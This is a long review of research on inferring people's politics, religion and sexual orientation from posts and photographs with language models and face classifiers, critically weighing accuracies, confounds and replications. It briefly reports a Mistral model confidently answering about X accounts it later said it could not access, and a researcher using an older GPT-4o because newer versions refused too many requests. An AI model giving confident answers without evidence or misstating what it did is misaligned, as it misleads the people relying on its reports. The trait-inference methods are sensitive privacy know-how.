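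The test also left out everyone who supports neither party, and it included almost equal numbers of each party's supporters. The models had to pick one of the two parties, so with the same prompt they would assign a party to every independent and non-voter in the general public.

The models may have seen the answers during training. The Debate.org arguments and profiles had been public for years when OpenAI and Meta trained the models, and neither company discloses exactly what text it used. Lee and colleagues say they cannot rule out that this affected the results.

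However, both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. GPT-4o was better than Llama at single texts, so today's models may well do better than both, especially at catching indirect references. But they cannot find evidence that a text doesn't contain, and newer models did not always do better at this task in a test of models that browse the web.

### Judging a message and judging a person

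Some published accuracies for language models are far higher than 65% or even 80%. They usually come from an easier task.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used the model Llama 3.3 70B to place political posts on a left–right scale. In an initial check on two sets of political statements, the model correctly labeled 98% of one set and 84.5% of the other. Each label described the statement itself, so the text contained all the evidence for it.

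*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could name a politician's party from one message on X. GPT-4 was right for 93.4% of American messages. It beat human coders and trained classifiers in all 11 countries and every language tested, which is some of the best evidence that these abilities are not limited to English. It did especially well on messages that relied on unspoken references or knowledge of the context.

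| What the model judged | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paired left- and right-leaning statements | Llama 3.3 70B | 98% correct |
| Statements based on a Pew survey of voters' values | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% correct |
| One message by an American politician | GPT-4 | 93.4% correct |
| One text by a Reddit or Debate.org partisan | GPT-4o | Macro F1 of 0.62 to 0.65 |

Politicians write to promote their party, so nearly every message contains a clue to which party that is. A private person's message may have nothing to do with politics and describe, for example, a broken dishwasher. GPT-4's 93.4% accuracy on politicians' messages is therefore good evidence of how well it understands political language, but very little evidence of how often it could identify a stranger's party.

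### Models that look people up

Some language models can browse the web, so a user does not need to collect the posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh and colleagues gave models only an X username and asked for the person's age, gender, social class and politics.

Their main test used 1,384 people who had answered a survey in 2018 and shared their Twitter accounts. About 43% of the original sample lived in Britain and 18% in the United States, and most of the others were from Canada, Spain, Italy and Portugal. This sample is closer to the general public than Lee and colleagues' partisans, because nobody had to post about politics to be in it.

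The models got politics wrong more often than any other trait. GPT-4o was right for more than half of the participants, but o3, a newer OpenAI model, was not. Alizadeh and colleagues consider GPT-4o's result well above chance because there were three possible answers, but a program that always answered "moderate" might have done as well or better, since they had merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into that answer. The survey answers were also years old when the models read the accounts, and some people will have changed their minds. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals or moderates, so a list of conservatives it compiled would be less complete than a list of liberals.

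A smaller experiment showed that a model's confident answer does not prove it has read anything. The researchers created 48 fake X accounts with known traits, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still guessed the politics of the suspended accounts, although only a name and a picture were visible. A model from the French company Mistral also answered the questions, mostly wrongly, but when the researchers asked it to explain one answer, it replied that it could not access individual Twitter accounts.

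One remedy is to let the model give no answer. *GraphProfiler* (2026), which covers traits such as age, income and birthplace, includes a prompt instructing the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. A similar instruction would probably leave many ordinary users without a political label, but that would reflect the evidence better than a guess based on a profile picture.

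### Estimating votes from accounts

Pollsters can also use these guesses to estimate how a state will vote, and they can tolerate many errors about individuals if the errors cancel out. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, tested this approach on the 2020 American presidential election with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took X accounts that had mentioned Trump or Biden, gave the model each user's profile text and ten recent posts, and had it fill in a survey on the user's behalf, including age, income, education and vote.

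The researchers put the questions in random order because they expected each answer to influence the next. A model that has just described someone as highly educated may be more likely to call them a Democrat, regardless of what the person wrote.

Cerina and Duch compared the model's labels with those of paid online workers who saw the same posts, because nobody knew how the account holders had voted. For the 2020 vote, the model and the workers agreed on about 81% of 3,537 accounts. When both named one of the two main parties, they chose the same one 97% of the time. But each marked more than 350 accounts as non-voters, and only 71 accounts were in both groups. People who post about Trump or Biden seem to make their side fairly obvious, but not whether they will vote. Agreement with the workers is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with the person's actual vote, since a sarcastic post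 could fool the model and the worker in the same way.

Cerina and Duch then turned the labels into state forecasts. They divided American adults into 117,844 types by state, age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and previous vote, estimated how each type would vote, and combined the estimates, weighting each by the number of people of that type in the population. They also used national polling averages to correct for the shortage of Republicans on X.

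The typical error in the margin between the parties was 6 percentage points per state, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Adding the actual national swing to each state's 2016 result gave an error of only 3 points, though no forecaster could have known that swing in advance. Because states tend to vote as they did last time, and the statistical model included past results, a good state forecast is weak evidence that the labels for individual people were right.

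*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer the votes of 1,054 X users shortly before the 2024 election. It predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), while repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45. The prompt gave the model the 2020 results for each user's state and required an answer to every question, so the guess for someone who had posted nothing political could reflect only where they lived. Cerina used an early version of GPT-4o because later ones refused too many requests.

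Language models differ from older methods most clearly in price. In a 2023 version of their paper, Cerina and Duch estimated that labelling an account cost about $1.50 with human workers and less than one cent with GPT-3.5. At those prices, labelling all 492,539 users whose posts they had collected would cost about $740,000 by hand and less than $5,000 by machine.

### Religion and private chats

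There is much less evidence about religion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists it among the traits a model can infer from ordinary text, but the worked example is about location. In the example, a writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout and the price of karak, a spiced tea, which suggest the writer is in Qatar. The writer also mentions how crowded a mall was before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. A model asked about religion would probably answer "Muslim", but a Christian or Hindu living in Qatar might also use the prayer to give the time of day.

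Testing this properly would be difficult. Reddit has forums for Catholics, Jews, former Muslims and former Mormons, and researchers could label users by the forums they post in, as Lee and colleagues did for politics. But people who post in such a forum have come close to stating that they hold a faith or have left one, so a high score on those users would not show that a model can identify believers who keep quiet about their religion.

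People who keep their faith off public forums may still reveal it to a chatbot, for instance by asking when a fast begins. Staab and colleagues warned that a chatbot could be designed to draw out personal information through harmless-looking questions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their past conversations. The participants were more often curious than upset. They disliked inferences that misrepresented them, and were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. But all of them had agreed to share their chat histories for the study, and people with more to hide would probably have declined.

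## Sexual orientation from dating-site photographs

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a program could often tell from photographs whether a person was gay, and did so more accurately than human judges. When news of the paper came out in September 2017, before the journal had printed it, two large American LGBTQ organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called it "junk science". Researchers have argued ever since about what the program was detecting, and an anonymous critic has questioned whether the published numbers are right.

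### The 2018 experiment

Wang and Kosinski took the photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. They inferred orientation from the gender of the partner each person was looking for, and left out bisexual people. They kept only white users aged 18 to 40, then randomly removed some so that the gay and heterosexual groups had about the same size and ages. This left 35,326 pictures of nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women.

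Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers describing the face. They compressed these to 500 with singular value decomposition, the technique Kosinski had used on Facebook likes, and fed them into separate logistic regression models for men and women. They tested the models with 20-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they showed the same kind of pictures to paid online workers.

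The table gives each AUC, followed by the approximate share of people it would classify correctly in an evenly split group.

| Who judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Program, one picture | 0.81 (73%) | 0.71 (65%) |
| Program, five pictures per person | 0.91 (83%) | 0.83 (75%) |
| Human judges, one picture | 0.61 (58%) | 0.54 (53%) |

In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang compare the program's accuracy to that of mammograms and refer to "an accuracy of 91%". That figure is the AUC for men with five pictures each, not the share of men classified correctly. In the general population, where gay men are a small minority, many of the men the program flagged as gay would be heterosexual.

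Wang and Kosinski concluded from the human judges' scores that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on quantitative claims, objects that the comparison was unfair because the program had learned from thousands of labelled pictures, while the judges had no practice. People may notice a baseball cap, glasses or sideburns as easily as a program does but not know how much each should change their guess. A program trained to play blackjack would also beat untrained players, but that would not show that it could see cards hidden from them.

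### The hormone hypothesis

The most disputed part of the paper was its explanation, which relied on prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, people become gay partly because they were exposed to unusual levels of androgens (male sex hormones) in the womb, low for males and high for females. Androgens also help shape the face, so if the theory is right, gay men should have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones.

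Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the program rated most and least likely to be gay. The average face of the men rated most likely had a narrower jaw, longer nose and larger forehead than that of the men rated least likely, while for women it had a larger jaw and smaller forehead. A model they trained only on the outline of the face had an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They thought grooming was an unlikely explanation for this result, since people cannot easily change the shape of their jaw.

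However, the outline of a face in a photograph depends on camera angle, hair and lighting. Calling Bullshit adds that the average faces came from the 100 pictures the program classified with the highest confidence, so they exaggerate whatever differences exist. The case study also points out that the theory was at little risk of being refuted, because if the faces had not differed, its supporters could have said that prenatal hormones mainly affect behaviour.

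In the version of their paper that circulated in 2017, Wang and Kosinski concluded that the results gave the theory "strong support". But in their *Author Note*, they say that the study was never intended to explore the theory, and that its agreement with the theory is a reason to trust the classifier. If the theory is needed to justify trusting the classifier, the classifier's results are not good evidence for the theory.

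Kosinski and Wang said they aimed to warn the public. They write that the results "terrified" them, that they thought hard about whether to publish, and that they used only existing tools to avoid helping anyone who wanted to expose gay people. They point out that grooming habits that reveal sexual orientation would also threaten privacy, so the warning does not depend on the hormone theory. By 2021, Kosinski was saying that such research concerned facial images rather than faces, and that images also contain self-presentation, head orientation and differences in picture quality (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2021).

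### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, made the most detailed case that the program relied on self-presentation. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell worked on AI at Google, and Todorov was a Princeton psychologist who studied how people judge faces. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about things like make-up, beards and glasses, along with questions about gender and orientation.

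The answers differed between groups in ways that matched Wang and Kosinski's average faces. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than heterosexual women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often and more often liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee.

To show how much such habits reveal, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues invented a simple rule for pairs of women, one lesbian and one heterosexual. The rule was to guess that the woman wearing eyeshadow was heterosexual if only one wore it, and otherwise to toss a coin. This was right for 63% of pairs. A simple classifier that used six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, was right for 70%. Choosing the taller woman as the lesbian was right for only 51%, even though women over six feet tall were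 about four times as common among lesbians, because hardly any women in either group were that tall.

The 70% is directly comparable with the program's 71% for women, since both refer to pairs. The similar scores show that self-presentation could have been enough to produce the program's result for women, but they do not prove that the program relied on it. The essay gives no equivalent figure for men, for whom the program scored 81%.

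The survey also suggested simpler explanations for two differences that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. They had suggested that gay men might have thinner beards because of low androgen exposure before birth, but gay and bisexual men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men in the survey, so the difference looks more like fashion. They had also noted that heterosexual men's average face was darker and that testosterone can darken the skin. In the survey, men attracted only to women were 29% more likely to work outdoors, so sun exposure could explain the darker skin.

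Camera angle might explain the differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look bigger and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that heterosexual men tend to hold the camera low and heterosexual women high, while gay people photograph themselves from straight ahead. They based this on how visible the nostrils were in the average faces and did not measure the angle of individual pictures.

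Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face was built to recognise the same person in different pictures, so its output should mostly be unaffected by anything that changes from one picture to the next. But the output still contains some of that information. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on it that could tell happy expressions from neutral ones 92% of the time. Another classifier picked out the faces turned to the right in a set of 576 pictures without a mistake.

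Experiments with human judges give mixed evidence. In one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures posted by friends. In another, by Tabak and Zayas, students were right 60% of the time, even though the researchers had excluded all pictures with glasses, jewellery or scars. The pictures still showed facial expressions, so the result does not isolate the effect of facial structure.

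### People who want to be recognised

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, objected that both the Tabak and Zayas experiment and the 2018 study treated orientation as something a face reveals involuntarily. "Gaydar" originally meant the ability of gay people to recognise each other in a society where most of them were hiding. It relied on clothes, voice, posture and topics of conversation, and the signals were often deliberate and meant to be noticed only by other gay people. Using a set of cropped face photographs, half of them of gay people, removes nearly all of that context. Any signals that remain may still be deliberate, and researchers who overlook this can mistake them for biology.

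Everyone labelled gay in the dating-site data had publicly advertised for a partner of the same sex. Wang and Kosinski also tested the program on about 900 white men from Facebook, but these men had also said they were looking for a male partner, and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Gelman and colleagues say the program worked less well on them, while Kosinski and Wang call the accuracy comparable. Neither sample included people who conceal their orientation, who have the most to fear from such a program. Cohen and Ruths had found much the same weakness in early Twitter studies. A closeted man may avoid the styles the program associates with gay men, or he may follow them without noticing, and the published accuracy doesn't show which is more common.

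Gelman and colleagues found the classification results interesting and did not reject them. They recommended adding a third category for people the classifier is unsure about, partly because sexual orientation is not binary.

### Two replications

Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* says two research teams have replicated the study with their own data. Both found AUCs well above 0.5, though the pattern differed. The first two rows below are for one picture per person, and the last combines the scores from all of each person's pictures.

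| Study | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study* | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dawei Wang (2022), in *Where Do We Come From?* | 0.66 | 0.70 |

For a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner collected 20,910 photographs of people from many countries, most of them white or Asian, and followed nearly the same method. He then tested several of the critics' explanations.

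Facial hair and glasses had little effect on accuracy for men. In the sample, 57% of heterosexual men and 44% of gay men had facial hair, but the AUC was still 0.67 when Leuner balanced the groups so that half of each had it. Balancing for glasses gave the same result. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation (at most 0.16). But Leuner had already discarded pictures in which the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, so the test could not detect an effect of steeper angles.

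Leuner also ran the program on six portraits of Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, who had each posed once in a stereotypically heterosexual style and once in a stereotypically gay one. Each person got the same label both times. Leuner calculates that three models would be this consistent by chance only once in 512 tries, but the calculation treats the two portraits of each person as unrelated. A network built to recognise the same face in different pictures should give similar numbers for both, even if those numbers have nothing to do with orientation.

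Leuner blurred each picture into a grid of 5 by 5 coloured squares, in which no facial feature is visible. A model trained on these grids still had an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, only 0.05 below the scores for the full pictures. When he reduced each picture to a single colour, the model performed close to chance.

The blurred grids point to a serious weakness in the replication. Leuner's program may have partly learned which website a picture came from. All the heterosexual people's photographs came from one general dating website, where he had found too few gay users. More than 90% of the gay people's photographs he downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for lesbians. Leuner mentions that websites may compress pictures differently, and that a model could easily detect this. The sites may also have attracted people from different countries, with different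 skin colours, cameras and lighting, and he did not match the groups for ethnicity.

The thesis gives little support to the claim about face shape. A model that used only the positions of facial features scored 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women, so those positions did contain some information about sexual orientation. But the outline of the face, one of the best predictors in Wang and Kosinski's data, was among the worst in Leuner's, and a biological difference in jaw shape should not disappear when researchers use different photographs.

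Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the 2018 paper, avoided the website problem by taking every picture from one American dating site. His sample contained 5,124 men and 10,340 women, all apparently white and aged 18 to 40, and he matched gay and heterosexual users by age and number of pictures. In his dissertation he thanks Kosinski among the editors and reviewers, but the data were new. This is the better of the two replications. Even with five pictures per person, its AUC for men was 0.80, well below Wang and Kosinski's 0.91.

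Wang first used commercial software to measure 12 aspects of self-presentation, including smiles, glasses and head angle. Together they predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men, so they could account for only part of the full model's performance.

He then covered the centre of every picture with a growing rectangle and retrained the model at each of 29 steps. The model's AUC fell as the rectangle grew, but stayed above chance even when the rectangle hid the whole face and left only a thin border covering 3.3% of the picture. Kosinski and Wang had cited maps of the areas the program relied on as evidence that it didn't use the background. Dawei Wang's crops matched theirs, so the background of their pictures probably contained usable information too.

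The dissertation overstates how much the background revealed. It reports a difference of 2.3 standard deviations for women when half of each picture was hidden, and calls this huge. By the formula that links such distances to AUC, a difference that large would give an AUC of about 0.95, far above the 0.70 for the uncovered pictures. The figure must therefore measure something other than the distance between gay and heterosexual women's scores.

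Gay men's pictures were also brighter than heterosexual men's, by about as much in the background as on the face, so lighter skin alone would not explain the difference. Dawei Wang suggests that the cause may be filters, flash or a preference for taking pictures outdoors. In the journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), he reports that the average brightness of red, green and blue in each picture was enough to classify people better than chance. Blurring or covering a face may therefore not protect the person in the picture.

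None of these tests rules out a difference in facial structure. The AUC fell when the rectangle covered the face, so the face contained information that the border did not, but that information could have come from make-up or expressions as well as bone structure. Separating these would require photographs taken under identical conditions, as researchers later tried for political orientation, or three-dimensional measurements of people's heads, which Calling Bullshit recommends.

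### The disputed data

A more serious challenge concerns the 2018 numbers themselves. A psychologist who wished to remain anonymous sent Gelman a collaborator's reanalysis of the data and code that Wang and Kosinski had put online. Gelman published extracts on his blog under the title *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. The post refers to files from February 2023, so it appeared in that month or later.

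The first complaint is about how many people were in the study. Wang and Kosinski had described removing some users at random to balance the groups. The critics shuffled the full dataset five million times, applied the published removal procedure after each shuffle, and counted who remained:

| | Reported in the paper | Range over five million shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 3,947 | 3,994 to 4,110 |
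| Lesbians | 3,441 | 3,760 to 3,846 |

The critics concluded that someone must have put the data in order by hand. They also say that the online files changed between early 2022 and February 2023, after which the procedure gave the same counts every time, but these still didn't match the paper's. Gelman was not convinced that manual ordering was the only explanation, but agreed that the dataset had apparently not been created quite as the paper described.

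The second complaint is about accuracy. The critics shuffled the data in the 2023 files once, repeated the analysis, and found every AUC below 0.57. The paper had reported 0.81 and 0.71 for single pictures. Gelman thought this pointed to a large systematic error, but he had not examined the raw data or run the code.

The online files also differ from the ones Wang and Kosinski analysed. To protect the people in the pictures, they had removed some variables, added a little random noise to the ages and face descriptors, and changed the order of the descriptors. According to a note in the code, results may therefore be "minimally different". Noise in the ages could change which users the balancing step removes, which might explain a difference of 47 men but seems less likely to explain one of more than 300 women. A little noise also should not lower an AUC from 0.81 to 0.57.

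The shuffling itself might have caused the drop in AUC. Suppose the files keep people's orientations in one table and their face descriptors in another, and the code matches them by position, the tenth label with the tenth face. Shuffling only the first table would then pair nearly every face with someone else's orientation, and the AUC would fall to about 0.5. If instead each label stayed with its own face, the order of the rows should barely affect the result, and a collapse would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the original analysis. Another possible mistake, including pictures of the same person in both the training and the test data, would normally raise the AUC, so it is an unlikely cause of the drop.

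Someone with the files could settle much of this by running the code twice, once without shuffling and once with a shuffle shown to keep every label with its face. Until an identified researcher publishes such a check, the charge of manipulated data remains unproven. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note* does not address the charge, but its last listed update, in March 2022, came before the blog post.

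If the allegation is correct, the high scores for men would be unsupported. Neither replication reached those scores with single pictures. Dawei Wang's AUCs of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women come from other photographs, so they would not be affected. In an evenly split group, they correspond to classifying about 62% of men and 65% of women correctly.

### Faces drawn by AI

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) studied stereotypes about gay people in vision-language models, AI systems that handle both pictures and text. They had image models from Google and OpenAI make several versions of each of 1,002 computer-generated faces, some meant to look gay and some meant to look straight, without flags, symbols or extra people.

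Datta and colleagues then trained ordinary image classifiers to tell the two kinds of picture apart. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time for Google's model and 87% to 88% for OpenAI's. As a control, the researchers randomly split the "gay" pictures into two sets, did the same with the "straight" ones, and had classifiers try to tell the two sets within each group apart. Accuracy was close to 50%, the rate expected by chance.

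The classifier was 85% accurate on pictures cropped to the face, so the background was not responsible for its success. That success depended partly on expression. The "gay" versions from OpenAI's model had wider and more open mouths, and accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers kept only faces with fairly neutral mouths. The classifier relied most on skin and hair, and it gave hair about twice as much weight in female-looking faces as in male-looking ones. Datta and colleagues connect this with the old stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

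An image model generated the people in these pictures, so they have no sexual orientation, and each label only records the instruction given to the model. An accuracy of 88% means that the image model draws "gay" faces consistently, which it would also do if its depiction of gay people were entirely wrong. These percentages are therefore not evidence that anyone can recognise a gay person.

The rest of the study suggests that stereotypes account for much of it. When the models wrote short character sketches of the people in the pictures, without being told which version they were seeing, they more often described the "gay" people as working in fashion and theatre and the "straight" people as playing football. A classifier could also distinguish the faces that Google's and OpenAI's models drew for people with and without a criminal record 71% to 87% of the time. Accuracy was about 97% in an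 early attempt, but only because the model added police placards and mugshot backgrounds. Qwen, a Chinese model, drew "gay" and "straight" faces as distinctly as the others did, but its "criminal" and "innocent" faces were hard to tell apart. If the models had all learned the same facts about faces, they would probably agree more closely.

Stereotypes can overlap with facts. The models were trained on pictures of real people, and the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that some differences in make-up and glasses are real on average. To measure how well the AI-made faces reflect real differences, researchers would have to train a classifier on them and test it on photographs of people who have stated their orientation. Datta and colleagues did not do this, and for ethical reasons used almost only artificial faces. When they asked the models directly whether a person in a picture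 was gay, the models consistently declined to answer.

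## Political orientation from faces

Kosinski's 2021 study of political orientation used much the same method as the dating-site study of sexual orientation, with about thirty times as many photographs. Critics again objected that the program might depend on how people pose and groom themselves. To test this, Kosinski later photographed students under controlled conditions. A Danish team ran a separate experiment on election candidates. Predictions in all three studies were modestly better than chance, and the margins tended to shrink when researchers removed clues other than the face itself.

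### A million profile pictures

Nine in ten of the 1,085,795 pictures came from a dating website. The rest came from American Facebook users who had taken an online personality questionnaire between 2007 and 2012. Kosinski trained a model on each of four samples and calculated its AUC twice, first for all liberal–conservative pairs and then only for pairs of the same gender and ethnicity who were at most a year apart in age. The percentages in brackets are roughly the share of people each model would classify correctly in a group split evenly between liberals and conservatives.

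| Sample | People | All pairs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site, United States | 862,770 | 0.72 (66%) | 0.68 (63%) |
| Dating site, Canada | 67,122 | 0.71 (65%) | 0.68 (63%) |
| Dating site, United Kingdom | 47,885 | 0.70 (64%) | 0.65 (61%) |
| Facebook, United States | 108,018 | 0.73 (67%) | 0.71 (65%) |

The pictures therefore contained information about people's politics beyond their age, gender and ethnicity. That information predicted political orientation about as accurately as basic demographics, from which Kim and Zilinsky correctly predicted the party of 63% of Americans.

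The matching was imperfect because it relied on commercial software that estimated people's age, gender and ethnicity from their pictures. The software recognised only four ethnic groups (white, black, East Asian and Indian), and it agreed with a human assistant on 88% of the faces the assistant checked. But when Kosinski used the assistant's ethnicity labels and people's stated ages and genders for 27,023 Facebook pictures, the AUC was still 0.71, so errors by the software probably don't explain the result. More importantly, he did not match people on income, education, religion or where they lived, any of which might affect how someone looks in a photograph.

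Kosinski also tested each model on the three samples it had not learned from, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.71. He reports an average of 0.68, but this seems to include the four results for models tested on their own samples. Without those, the results in the paper's table average 0.665. This is still good evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of one website. It is weaker evidence that what they learned is universal, because the samples came from three rich, mostly English-speaking countries and Kosinski did not match the pairs in this test.

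To find out what the models were using, he had software estimate some visible features of the Facebook pictures. Head orientation alone gave an AUC of 0.58 and emotional expression 0.57, while facial hair and glasses were barely better than chance (0.51 to 0.52). Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and to look surprised more often and disgusted less often. Together, these features reached only 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the full model.

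The rest of that gap cannot safely be attributed to bone structure, because the list of features left out make-up, suntan, lighting and picture quality, and the software's estimates of expression and pose were rough. Kosinski writes that better measurements of such things "could fully account for the predictability". Alexander Todorov, who had criticised the sexual orientation study, similarly said in VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features* that patterns found in millions of self-posted photographs may have little to do with facial features.

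The paper also compares the model with a 100-question personality test, which predicted the Facebook users' politics with an AUC of only 0.66. The test was a weak benchmark because it measured traits such as openness and conscientiousness, and Kosinski had removed its two questions about voting because he was using them to label people. One direct question about tax or abortion might well have predicted politics better than either the test or the model.

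### Leaving out the middle

On the dating site, 27% of users called themselves conservative or very conservative, and 23% liberal or very liberal. Kosinski left out everyone else, including the 17% who were centrists and the 26% who did not know.

Facebook users counted as conservative only if they had a conservative or Republican label in their profile, agreed that they tended to vote for conservative candidates, and disagreed that they tended to vote for liberal ones. Liberals had to meet the reverse criteria. Based on how many people gave each answer, at most about 55% could have met either definition. These strict labels may be one reason the Facebook model had the highest AUC, even though it was trained on only an eighth as many pictures as the American dating-site model.

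The models could only classify people as liberal or conservative, so using one on the general public would also put one of those labels on the people Kosinski left out. If about 50 of 100 randomly chosen American dating-site users call themselves liberal or conservative, the model would classify about 33 of them correctly and 17 incorrectly. It would also label the other 50, who chose neither description, so only a third of the 100 would get a label that matches what they said about themselves.

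Kosinski correctly argues that people describe their own politics imprecisely, and that the resulting errors in his labels lower the method's measured accuracy. But dropping moderates, who are the hardest to classify, raises it. In the Twitter survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, the AUC for political vocabulary was 0.79 for people at the two extremes and 0.59 for moderates. Faces may well show a similar decline.

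### Danish candidates and their collars

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) used pictures that candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had supplied to the national broadcaster. They labelled each candidate left- or right-wing by party, and dropped local parties without a clear ideology. They removed 118 candidates who did not look ethnically European, because these candidates were much more likely to be on the left. The abstract gives the final sample as 3,323 people, but the methods section gives it as 3,288.

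Kosinski had fed the output of an existing face recognition network into a simple regression. Rasmussen and colleagues instead retrained a general image network on the photographs themselves, with separate versions for men and women. They converted every photograph to black and white because red stands for the left in Denmark and blue for the right, so a candidate's clothes might reveal their party.

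The networks were right for 61% of men and 61% of women. The comparable figure for Kosinski's American dating-site users is 66%.

Accuracy for men was initially 65%, but heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, showed that the network was relying partly on shirt collars. When the researchers cropped the men's pictures again, to the face alone, accuracy fell to 61%. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that the usual crop includes material from outside the face, which could have inflated the results of earlier studies too.

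The researchers then looked for facial features that correlated with the networks' predictions. The happier a candidate looked, the more likely the networks were to predict "right-wing", with correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women, though candidates can choose whether to smile. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.11 with right-wing predictions for women and almost none for men, and a wide, "masculine" face made no difference. These correlations are with the networks' predictions, not the candidates' actual parties, and are too small to explain most of the predictions.

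A more basic problem with the 61% is that the researchers don't say what share of the candidates was on each side, as Hedrih (2023) points out in *Scientists use deep learning algorithms to predict political ideology*, a news article about the study. If 61% were right-wing, a program that always answered "right-wing" would be as accurate as the networks. The paper compares its result with a coin toss, which is right half the time whatever the mix, so the comparison doesn't show whether the networks did better than such a program.

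The test groups were also small, because only 15% of the pictures, about 490, were set aside for testing. If women made up the same share of these as of the candidates before the final exclusions, about 150 of the pictures showed women, and the 61% accuracy for women has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. When Rasmussen and colleagues tried the networks on members of the Danish parliament, accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men.

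### Students without make-up

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tried to eliminate self-presentation. They used photographs of 591 people (average age 22) taken at a private American university in 2018 and 2019. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off all jewellery, shaved off facial hair and wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. Hair ties and a headband held their hair back. Participants sat upright in front of a plain background, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces.

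The researchers placed each student on a scale from conservative to liberal using five questions about voting and political views. They used a version of the network from the 2021 study to turn each face into 256 numbers. They then predicted each student's position with a model trained on all the other students.

They also tested what the face added to demographics. They first predicted each student's politics from age, gender and ethnicity. Then they tried to predict from the face how much more liberal or conservative the student was than this first prediction. The last column below gives the typical error, on a scale where guessing the average for everyone has an error of 1.

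| What the model predicted, and from what | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, from age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 | 0.973 |
| Politics, from the face | 0.21 | 0.988 |
| The remainder, from the face | 0.22 | 0.976 |
| Politics, from demographics and the face | 0.31 | 0.950 |

The main result is the correlation of 0.22, which is small but very unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in political orientation that the prediction accounts for, about 5%.

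The typical error shrinks even less, because it depends on the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, and √(1 − 0.22²) is about 0.976. Using the photographs to guess each student's position therefore reduces the typical error by only about 2.4% compared with guessing the average every time.

Another way to picture the result is to imagine using the model to sort students into a more liberal half and a more conservative half. If both the predictions and the true scores followed a bell curve, the share in the correct half would be 1/2 + arcsin(0.22)/π, or about 57%. (If the students belonged to two distinct groups of equal size, the same correlation would mean about 59%. The share is lower here because many students on a continuous scale are close to the dividing line.)

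Kosinski and colleagues note that job interviews predict job performance about as well as faces predict political orientation, with a correlation of 0.20. The comparison is fair, but it may partly reflect how poorly interviews predict performance. The researchers also acknowledge that a prediction this weak cannot establish any one person's views.

Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 result into a correlation of 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. Among the students, faces explained about 4% without demographic controls. Self-presentation is probably only part of the reason for the difference. The new model also learned from less than a thousandth as many faces, and most of the students were liberal, which left little variation to predict. Kosinski and colleagues think that a larger and more varied sample would give a higher figure. They are probably right, but how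 much higher is unknown.

### Eleven raters

The abstract of the 2024 paper says that people did almost as well as the program, with a correlation of 0.21. Kosinski and colleagues had recruited online workers to rate five faces each, and after exclusions they kept 1,026 workers. They averaged the ratings of each face and compared the averages with the students' own answers, again after removing the effects of age, gender and ethnicity. The result depended heavily on how many ratings they averaged:

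| Ratings per face | Faces with that many ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 0.02 |
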